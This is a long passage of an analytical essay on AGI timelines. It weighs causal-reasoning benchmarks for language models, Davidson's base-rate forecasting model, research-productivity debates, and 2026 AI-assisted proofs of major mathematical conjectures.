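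A competent person might also guess the missing diagram or take a shortcut, so these results don't show that the models can't reason about causes. In the same study, every leading model scored about 50%, no better than guessing, on CounterBench, a different set of counterfactual questions. But GPT-5.5 had scored 94% on one of CLadder's types of counterfactual question. Either that earlier score came largely from shortcuts, or something about the new test, such as the requirement to answer in one word, lowered the models' scores.

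Familiar words also affect how well models answer causal questions. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" in CLadder questions with placeholders, but kept the numbers and causal relations the same. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. It fell most on subjects where people already have strong causal beliefs, including a drop of 21 points on vaccines. Nine much larger models lost almost as much on average. But all these models had to answer without working through the problem first, and they weren't far above chance even with the original words.

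*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found no sign that models answered causal questions about a sentence better when they had seen it in training, which is evidence against simple recall. The models in that comparison were small and old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

To compare the levels more fairly, *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has questions at all three levels about each of 4,145 short texts. It includes only causes and effects that leading models couldn't connect without reading the text. Each question has five possible answers.

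| | Finding a cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The models were nearly as good as people at finding causes but much worse at counterfactuals. Li and colleagues examined one model's counterfactual mistakes and found that about half were claims the text didn't support.

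A counterfactual question can be harder because it requires working backwards to something hidden. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues tested this with short computer programs in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025). In one, a hidden number r lies between 2 and 8. If the input x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5, and x × r otherwise. For other inputs, it returns r − x. Suppose an input of 20 gave 23. To find what an input of 10 would have given, one first has to work out that r was 3, which makes the answer −7.

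Models did well when Vashishtha and colleagues revealed the hidden numbers, leaving only an intervention to work out. On the full problem, where they also had to infer those numbers, accuracy dropped by 25–40%, even for leading 2025 models such as o4-mini. Reinforcement learning on these puzzles made small models 1.5 to 2 times as accurate on the programs and also helped them with counterfactual math word problems. Training them to copy a stronger model's reasoning helped only on programs like those in the training set.

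Newer models do much better on problems they can't have memorised. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates new causal systems, each with a story and a table of data. In one story, an unrecorded soil property affects both erosion and whether farmers irrigate. An agent has to decide which variables it must not adjust for when estimating the effect of irrigation. In some tasks the data can't settle the question, and the agent should decline to answer. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the pass-or-fail tasks, against about 81% for both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model attempted only about 34 such tasks, three times each.

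Scientists also have to collect the right data. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng et al., 2026) gave agents a budget for observations and experiments in a simulated population. The agents had to find which variables directly affect an outcome, and the variables had random names so that remembered facts wouldn't help. GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes in every problem in one test set.

Most other models did worse, usually because they never tested a variable or changed it without holding the others fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right causes in 14 of 15 problems when it received data from well-controlled experiments, but in only 9 when the other variables were free to change. With five-step written instructions, three weaker models ran proper experiments and solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the problems. A standard statistical procedure succeeded in 299 of 300 trials, so the weaker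 models were failing at something people already know how to do.

Other results are harder to interpret. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, found that an established algorithm recovered causal diagrams better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and that GPT-5.4's diagrams were no better than random ones. They present the comparison mainly as a check of their benchmark. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked language models open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, but another language model did the grading, and nobody knows the true answers.

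### Why a capable agent needs causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They measure decision quality by regret, δ, the difference between the best possible expected utility and the agent's. If δ is zero, the causal model is exact. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow at most in proportion to δ.

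The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a random person slept well. It is told that researchers made everyone exercise with probability q, and otherwise kept everyone awake. If exercise gives people an 80% chance of sleeping well, the overall chance is 0.8q, so the agent should switch its guess to "slept well" once q passes 62.5%. If exercise has no effect and the usual 50% sleep well, the overall chance is 0.5q, which never exceeds one half. The value of q at which the agent switches therefore shows what it has learned about the effect of exercise. With enough questions of this kind, an observer could reconstruct the whole causal diagram.

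The theorem applies to almost all environments, but its assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, and its decisions must not affect the environment. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned only part of the causal model. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), in which a language model proposes explicit causal mechanisms, cites the theorem but acknowledges that its limited tests can't establish that its method has identified the true causes.

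*General agents contain world models* gives a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. It also shows that agents that look only one step ahead don't need to learn how their actions change the world. Different abilities may therefore require different amounts of causal knowledge.

These theorems support Pearl's view that general AI needs causal knowledge. But they concern what the agent has learned, and don't require its builders to have a theory of causation or program one in. Richens and Everitt note that recent systems adapt to many tasks without explicitly using causal models, and that training can't produce a causal model if the data don't contain enough information to identify it.

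### Whether the historical rate still applies

AI may have advanced ahead of its theory, much as steam engines came before thermodynamics. If engineers can train a system to reason about causes without using Pearl's rules, a long wait for another theory of that importance needn't delay general AI. Alternatively, current systems may be weak on counterfactuals and experiments because they lack what the missing theory would provide.

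The recent tests favour the first reading, at least for the kinds of reasoning they cover. Scores rose a great deal within about a year, apparently because of more and better training rather than a new theory of causation.

However, theory did help in another way. Pearl and others worked out how to find the right answers to causal problems, so researchers can generate problems with known answers, which suit reinforcement learning. Nobody can yet do this for every part of scientific thinking. For example, the tests name the variables in advance, while a scientist often has to decide what the variables should be. If there is no good theory of how to choose variables, that skill may be much harder to train, and the second reading could still be right about it.

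The forecast depends heavily on which reading is used. If three breakthroughs are missing, the strict list's pace since 1933 gives a 10% chance of having them all within 20 years. At one every seven years, the gap between deep learning and the transformer, the chance is 54%. A forecaster who finds the two readings equally likely would average these to about 32%. How current AI developed suggests giving more weight to the faster rate, though that rate is based on a single gap.

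## Whether more researchers bring faster breakthroughs

Far more people do research now than in 1763 or 1933, and a rate of breakthroughs per calendar year doesn't account for that. The obvious alternative is a rate per researcher-year (one year of work by one person).

Apparently nobody has counted how many people worked on probability, decisions and causes in each decade. As an illustration, if their number grew by 4.3% a year from 1933 to 2026, the average rate for US researchers of all kinds from 1930 to 2014, the workforce of 2026 would be 50 times that of 1933. The table converts each wait on the strict list into years of work by a workforce of the 1933 size.

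| Wait | Calendar years | Years of work at the 1933 level |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov to von Neumann and Morgenstern | 11 | 14 |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern to Savage | 10 | 20 |
| Savage to Pearl | 34 | 183 |
| Since Pearl's 1988 book | 38 so far | 951 so far |

The first three waits average 72 units of work. If researchers had kept up that rate, they would have produced about 13 more breakthroughs since 1988, but the strict list has none. Slow recognition might explain this. If recognition takes 30 years, the work since 1988 that is old enough to be recognized would have produced only about one breakthrough, and chance could easily account for its absence. If slow recognition isn't the explanation, each researcher now produces far fewer breakthroughs than in the 1930s.

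AI research has grown faster than research in general. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by an average of 11.4% a year over the two decades to 2019, doubling about every six years. Research in general, growing at 4.3% a year, takes more than 16 years to double. Other measures of AI research give annual growth rates from 3% to 21%.

### Davidson's model

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson built a forecast of AGI that can be based on either the years that pass or the research done. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had learned each year only how much research and computing had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI.

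The model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession would give the founders of the field a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. Ambitious projects rarely go so well, so Davidson lets the forecaster choose a lower first-trial probability, 1/N. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

p = 1/(N + n/v)

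The smaller v is, the more each failure lowers the estimated chance of success. Davidson mostly sets v to 1, which gives even odds of success within the first N − 1 trials.

He chooses N by looking at four reference classes. His summary of the work, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, also gives the weight he assigns to each.

| Reference class | Suggested chance of success in the first year | Weight |
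|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, perhaps 1/300 to 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other ambitious technologies now in development | Below 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson lists 11 successes in the most heavily weighted class, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he also makes a more cautious estimate. The second class has only two members, the farming and industrial revolutions. The third class works as a check, since if every ambitious project had a high chance of success, we would expect more transformative inventions than the world gets.

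He settles on 1/300. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364. The probability of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Sixty-four years of failure lowered the yearly chance by less than a fifth, so Davidson concludes that they are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. The first-trial probability matters much more. Starting from 1/50 gives 12% by 2036, and starting from 1/1000 gives 1.5%.

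Davidson also tried a version in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs, keeping the chance of AGI within the first century of research at about 25%. The forecast probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one requirement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. A long list of requirements makes success in the early decades almost impossible, so the fixed 25% shifts to later decades. The model also assumes only that at least one requirement was still unmet in 2020. Believing that AGI needs many breakthroughs in total therefore doesn't by itself imply a long remaining wait. Someone who expects a long wait has to claim that several breakthroughs are still missing, or that AGI was always unlikely within a century.

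### Counting research and computing power

In a second version, each trial is a 1% increase in all the AI research ever done. Davidson bases this on an equation from the economist Charles Jones,

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If φ is below 1, as the historical evidence suggests, technology can keep growing by the same percentage each year only if the number of researchers keeps growing too. Davidson adds the assumption that every 1% rise in A is equally likely to produce AGI.

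A field that always grows at the same rate completes the same number of these trials each year, so a typical field gets the same forecast as before. Davidson takes 4.3% growth as typical and 11% as the figure for AI. Growth of 11% produces about 2.5 times as many trials a year, so counting each year of AI research as 2.5 ordinary years closely approximates his result. The 64 years of failure become 159, the next 16 years become 40, and the chance by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The forecast less than doubles because faster growth also increases the number of past failures. If 8.6% growth were typical of research fields, the chance would be 5.1%.

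Davidson's third version counts each 1% increase in the computing used to train the largest AI system. To compare computing with research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for an image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years. That is equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computing, and total AI research roughly doubled over the same period. He therefore treated five doublings of computing as equivalent to one doubling of research.

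He expected computing to become 100 times cheaper by 2036. The most expensive training run cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and he assumed this would rise to $100 million in a cautious forecast and $100 billion in an aggressive one. The cautious forecast gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036, and the aggressive one gives 13%. His central estimate rose to 15% after he considered how much computing brains and evolution use. Part of the rise comes from ignoring failures before computers came close to the brain's power, because he thought they reveal little.

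| What counts as a trial | Low, by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted average, with some chance that AGI is impossible | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For 2100, the weighted average is 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

### How the 2021 results look now

Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Extending the worked examples to the end of 2026 gives 2.6% if each trial is a year and 5% if each trial is an increase in research.

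These numbers now look too low. AI has improved enormously since 2021, but the model excludes AI capabilities by design, so each year without AGI lowers its probability of AGI by any fixed date. Meanwhile, people who follow the technology closely have come to expect AGI sooner. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that extremely capable AI was more likely than not within ten years, and Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three. Davidson offered his probabilities as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, and that evidence now matters much more.

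Computing also seems to have grown faster than his cautious forecast, which implied that the largest training run would use about 2,200 times as much computing in 2036 as in 2020. At the fourfold annual growth that Gundlach and colleagues report for the period to 2023, that increase would take under six years. A forecaster who measures trials by computing would therefore count the cautious scenario's 16 years of trials as complete by about 2026. Those trials didn't produce AGI, but they did produce much of the progress that has made people expect it sooner.

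### Conjectures as a base rate

Of Davidson's reference classes, mathematical conjectures have the best data and most closely resemble a missing theoretical breakthrough. He still gave them the least weight because he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. He derived their annual probability of 1/170 from the 117-year half-life in the AI Impacts study of conjectures on Wikipedia.

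To include unsolved conjectures, AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. At each age when someone resolved a conjecture, the method takes the fraction of conjectures open until then that stayed open, then multiplies these fractions together. If ten conjectures are open at age 50 and mathematicians settle one, the estimated share still open falls by a tenth. A conjecture posed 60 years ago and still open counts in that calculation but not in those for ages above 60.

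The exponential fit left out the last point, where no conjectures remained open after 750 years, because the spreadsheet function couldn't handle a zero. This probably matters little, since the curve predicts that only about 1% would still be open by then. The long end of the curve is also based on few conjectures.

With a first-trial probability of 1/170, Davidson's model gives a 6% chance of AGI by 2036 and 25% by 2100. A constant chance of 1/170 a year from 2021 would give 9% and 38%. His figures are lower because he uses the conjectures only to set the starting probability, then reduces it for the 64 years of failure to build AGI. But in the data, old conjectures were about as likely to be resolved each year as new ones, so if AGI resembled a conjecture, there would be little reason to reduce the probability.

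The half-life applies to one named problem, so it can't be compared directly with the gaps between breakthroughs in a field. A field with 100 open conjectures, each with a half-life of 117 years, would settle one about every 20 months. The curve also doesn't show whether problems are solved faster when there are more mathematicians, because it groups conjectures by age. A problem that was 50 years old in 1800 is grouped with one that was 50 years old in 2000.

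A conjecture also states in advance what would count as success, so the wait for a solution clearly starts when someone poses it and ends when someone solves it. Some breakthroughs on the strict list were a little like this. David Hilbert asked for axioms of probability in his 1900 list of problems, and Kolmogorov supplied them 33 years later. But nobody had asked for Pearl's networks in that way, so the wait for them has no clear start. Someone first had to see that there was a problem worth solving, and according to Physics World, posing problems takes a broader set of skills than solving them. The conjectures therefore probably suggest too short a wait for a theory nobody has asked for.

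Proving a mathematical conjecture and developing AGI are less different than they seem, because a precise question may still require new theory. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state, but Andrew Wiles had to develop many new tools to prove it. Some of the missing pieces of AGI, such as continual learning, already have names, though nobody has defined them as exactly as a conjecture.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

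Alexander's claim in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that advances keep a roughly constant pace assumes that added researchers make up for harder problems. The best-known evidence that problems do get harder comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divide economic growth into two parts:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

If growth stays level while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The number of components on a computer chip long doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, they estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. They found the same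 pattern everywhere they looked, including in individual products and firms.

Chip progress stayed roughly steady for decades, as Alexander's claim would predict, but only because companies kept adding researchers, which they can't do forever. Suppose the amount of AI research done each year has been growing by 11%, and then the number of researchers stops rising. With continued growth, the total research ever done would have doubled in under seven years. Without it, the total takes about ten years to double, then another 20, then another 40. If each doubling brings one breakthrough, the gaps between breakthroughs lengthen as soon as the number of researchers levels off.

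Several critics dispute the measure Bloom and colleagues used. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of steady percentage growth as the benchmark. Forty years of doubling every two years multiplies the number of components on a chip by about a million. If productivity is measured by components added instead of percentage growth, each researcher became tens of thousands of times more productive. Breakthrough counts have the same ambiguity, since an advance can be large in absolute terms or only relative to what people already knew.

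Others accept that growth has become more expensive but don't blame a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose on average, and firms whose patents grew faster still had faster productivity growth. But the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

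This seriously challenges the economic argument, but it is less relevant to theoretical breakthroughs. A firm can obtain more patents by patenting smaller ideas, and axioms aren't patented. The chip figures also don't depend on sales, because they compare the number of researchers with a technical result.

*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short forum post, accepts the findings but adds that people also get better at finding ideas. It argues that progress has sped up over the long run, so this improvement must usually have outweighed the growing difficulty. The strict list gives this some support, since four of its six entries have come since 1933, but the gaps between entries have lengthened since 1954.

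### Work that has to happen in sequence

Even if problems didn't get harder, doubling the number of researchers might not double the rate of breakthroughs. Benson-Tilsen expects many of the missing ideas to depend on earlier ones, and writes in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that "sequential progress can barely be sped up with more bodies".

A formula from computing shows how strong this limit can be. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence and n times as many people share the rest, the time falls to s + (1 − s)/n of what it was. Suppose a theory would take 30 years and half of that work is sequential. Ten times as many researchers would finish in 16.5 years, and adding more could never bring the time below 15 years.

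Extra researchers also duplicate work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second copy of a paper is worth almost nothing, whereas a second copy of a car is worth as much as the first. The history of these theories contains several near-copies. Laplace found Bayes's method independently, Kolmogorov independently reached conclusions like Solomonoff's, and two groups proved in the same year that Pearl's rules were complete. Such discoveries suggest that a field can lose a researcher without much delay, and that adding one may not bring the next idea much sooner.

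Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. This is nearly the opposite of Benson-Tilsen's view. They may disagree partly because Trammell is writing about technology in general, where engineers can test many designs at once, while Benson-Tilsen is thinking of a few deep ideas about intelligence.

Trammell expects the problem of dividing work to matter much more once AI can do research, because the number of researchers could then rise very quickly. If methods for coordinating them improve as quickly as their numbers grow, progress could keep accelerating as standard economic models predict. Slower improvement in coordination would delay the acceleration. In the worst case, progress would become faster than today but stop accelerating. Experiments add a further delay because some calculations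 in a training run must wait for earlier ones. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping, and says people have barely studied the question.

These disagreements can change a forecast severalfold. For example, suppose three breakthroughs are missing, and that they would arrive 18 years apart on average if research grew by an ordinary 4.3% a year. Suppose also that each 1% increase in total research is equally likely to bring the next breakthrough.

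| Growth of research over the next 20 years | Chance of all three breakthroughs |
|---|---|
| 4.3% a year | 10% |
| 11% a year | 51% |
| None, after growing by 11% a year until now | 17% |

If Benson-Tilsen is right that extra researchers hardly matter, the chance stays near 10% however fast the field grows, or falls lower if the ideas are also getting harder.

For foundational theories, the record since 1933 fits Benson-Tilsen's view better, because waits on the strict list grew longer while the research workforce grew many times larger. Alexander's landmarks fit his own view better, because the gaps between them shrank as AI research expanded, though the later landmarks may also be smaller advances. The growth of AI research is therefore a good reason to expect a shorter wait if AGI needs another advance like the transformer, but it deserves little weight if AGI needs another theory like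 Pearl's.

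## Whether AI now makes the breakthroughs itself

The rates calculated so far describe how fast people make discoveries. In 2026, AI systems began settling famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, some of them within hours. If they can also find the ideas that general AI still lacks, a rate based on human history is too slow. But people had already stated these problems exactly, and much of Kolmogorov's and Pearl's work was deciding what questions to ask.

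### Four problems settled in two months

On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. It concerns sets of equations such as x − y = 3, in which the numbers return to 0 after reaching some limit, like the hours on a clock. The conjecture says that if the limit is high enough, then even when 99% of the equations can hold at once, finding values that make just 1% of them hold is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also quickly solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes the first tangible progress, four papers that got people halfway to a proof after about 16 years.

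The AI was much quicker. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that the model used about three hours of computing on average for each solution it found. People chose the problems and had to make sense of the answers. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent most of the next few weeks studying the proof with Khot and other experts.

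In early November a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which dates from 2009. The result means that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote that human experts had since gone through and understood the proof.

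A person did more of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with the company's model Claude between 6 October and 16 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It limits the error in a standard estimate of how many prime numbers lie below any given number. Below a trillion, for example, the estimate is about 37.6 billion and is off by only 38,262.

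Alpöge chose the route, which adapts the method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method limits the number of points on a curve by constructing a function that equals zero many times over at each one. If a polynomial of degree d has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, N is at most d/m. Calculus shows whether a zero is repeated, but that technique doesn't work for whole numbers, so the new proof uses a long chain of transformations called theta lifts instead.

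Accounts differ on who thought of the chain. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with finding the substitute and Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

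The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of computer code, which specialists certified as correct within a day. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands it.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a much shorter proof, a five-page paper with Claude as its author, which settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain broad class, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, must keep some smaller part of that space within itself, as a rotation of ordinary space keeps its axis in place. Claude constructed an operator in that class that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, says that an internal model found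 the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

### How this compares with the past

People have never solved famous problems at this speed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. In the next 25 years, people solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

According to a ranking Mowshowitz cites, the October release settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, or 18%. AI Impacts found that conjectures listed on Wikipedia had a half-life of 117 years. At that pace, people would take about 33 years to settle the same share.

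The failures also matter for predicting when a particular breakthrough will come. OpenAI sorted its results into 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the 4,000 it tried. Peter Woit of Columbia University pointed out in *Slopocalypse* that some of the answers were also wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, all from a group without computer-checked proofs.

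However, a failure in one month is weak evidence about the next. In August an unreleased version of Claude raised the proportion of the relevant points known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote then that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself, but Alpöge and Claude had a proof three months later.

These successes also relied on ideas people already had. Alpöge started from Stepanov's method. In September two teams using AI solved versions of a famous problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on a strategy devised by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which departed radically from the methods most mathematicians were using. AI exploited that strategy very quickly.

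### Solving problems and creating theories

The speed of the AI companies' results alarmed many mathematicians. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners published the open letter *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports their warning that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics.

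They were defending their field, but the distinction also matters for a forecast, because solving an old problem doesn't always change how a field frames its questions.

In a July interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord said he thought AI could prove statements within an existing theory but hadn't shown that it could create a new one, though he accepted that it might learn to. Before Claude Shannon created information theory, nobody could ask a precise question about how much information a noisy channel can carry, because the concepts didn't exist. Similarly, people studied geometry for thousands of years without asking how many corners a four-dimensional cube has.

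The history of causal inference has examples of both kinds of work. After Pearl introduced his rules for interventions, it took people 11 years to prove that the rules were complete. An AI of 2026 might well have proved it in days. It's much less clear that the AI would have invented the do(x) notation, because nobody had asked for it and no proof checker could have shown that it was a good idea. Kolmogorov's book is an even harder case, since he mostly chose and arranged mathematics that others had found.

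But the distinction isn't completely clear, because work on an old problem can produce a new method that matters more than the problem. Pascal and Fermat answered a stated question about an interrupted game, and their answer gave people the concept of expected value.

There are signs that AI has started to produce such methods. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. By August, Maynard thought Claude's result on Riemann's problem seemed to supply the new idea the problem had needed, according to a quote in Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*.

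Moshkovitz went further in October. Her husband, Aaronson, reported in *The Mathocalypse* that she thought the Unique Games proof introduced a completely new construction. In an abstract reprinted by the blog feed Planet Musings (2026), she identifies it as a new kind of code, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test". A code, in this sense, spreads a message over many symbols so that someone can detect errors by reading only a few. She also finds two smaller ingredients interesting in their own right, including a simple quadratic that behaves in some ways like a linear function.

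Her judgement deserves a lot of weight because few people know the problem better. It also comes close to Benson-Tilsen's test, which is whether mathematicians regularly take new concepts from AI and build further theory on them. They have had only two months to do that with this concept.

A mathematician writing on Planet Musings in August proposed a similar test. The writer thought language models succeed mainly because they know a great deal and can try many approaches, including most of those a person would dismiss. People, in the writer's view, are better at sensing which approaches deserve more effort, so they can find solutions that a broad search would not reach. The writer would accept that AI had caught up if it found a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used an unexpected method that others rushed to apply. The Unique Games proof may meet the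 first half of that test, the use of an unexpected method.

Inventing a construction is a smaller achievement than founding a theory. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, *The month AI conquered math*). Andrew Sutherland of MIT was more impressed by Claude's work that summer, and told Axios that it showed AI could do interesting research, not only solve the problems people gave it (*AI is changing math*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who is generally very impressed by the October results, wrote that nobody could yet show that AI was better than people at making conjectures.

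### Whether anyone would notice a new theory

No concept or theory that originated with AI seems to have gained acceptance in probability, decision theory or causal inference. This is weak evidence that AI can't produce one, because only about seven months have passed since the result on Erdős's problem. If people produce a major theory in these fields once every 14 years and AI had made that rate ten times higher, the chance of seeing none in seven months would still be about 66%.

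A new theory might also go unrecognised, as Bayes's and Wright's did. Computer programs can check a proof, but people often need decades to find out whether a new way of thinking is good. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, gives the example of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits. Copernicus assumed the orbits were circles, so his predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's older, Earth-centred system. Someone training an AI to predict the planets' positions would have penalised it for the better theory.

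The way AI writes makes its breakthroughs harder to recognize. The physicist Matt Strassler complained on Planet Musings that most of OpenAI's October papers were long, technical and extremely difficult to read, and that there aren't enough experts to check them and extract what is useful. He compared the physicists Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman, who did some of the same calculations. Feynman became better known partly because others could easily use his methods. Kolmogorov's influence also came largely from writing a book that others could use as a manual. An AI that finds important ideas but buries them in hundreds of pages may not speed up a field much.

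This obstacle matters less if AI systems can use each other's ideas directly. They might build on a concept long before any person understands it, and a historian who counts breakthroughs from textbooks would miss the concept.

### AI research itself

The evidence about AI research is mixed, and it matters more than the evidence about pure mathematics to a forecaster who thinks the missing pieces are machine learning advances like the transformer.

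Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and published the results in November. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. When people graded the work against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Someone may still find a new framework by recombining old ideas, as Kolmogorov did, but only if they can tell which combination is worth keeping.

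In October, Google DeepMind reported that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to increases in its computing and investment. Decrypt reported these findings in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

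However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). His remark and the October findings could both be true, since AI's contribution may have grown in the meantime, or AI may have helped the company release models more often without making each one a bigger advance. The October findings deserve somewhat more weight because they include figures.

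Results in mathematics have changed some people's forecasts anyway. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

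Patel already had reason to be careful about this kind of inference. In his July interview, *Grant Sanderson*, he recalled asking Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be general AI. Sanderson had correctly predicted that it would be one more benchmark for AI to pass. Solving the Riemann hypothesis is a far greater achievement than winning a school competition, but people can check the answers to both.

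The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published two weeks after changing his mind, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Ord's median for AI that could take over the world and at least double the speed of science was 2038, though he gave that estimate in July, before the autumn's results.

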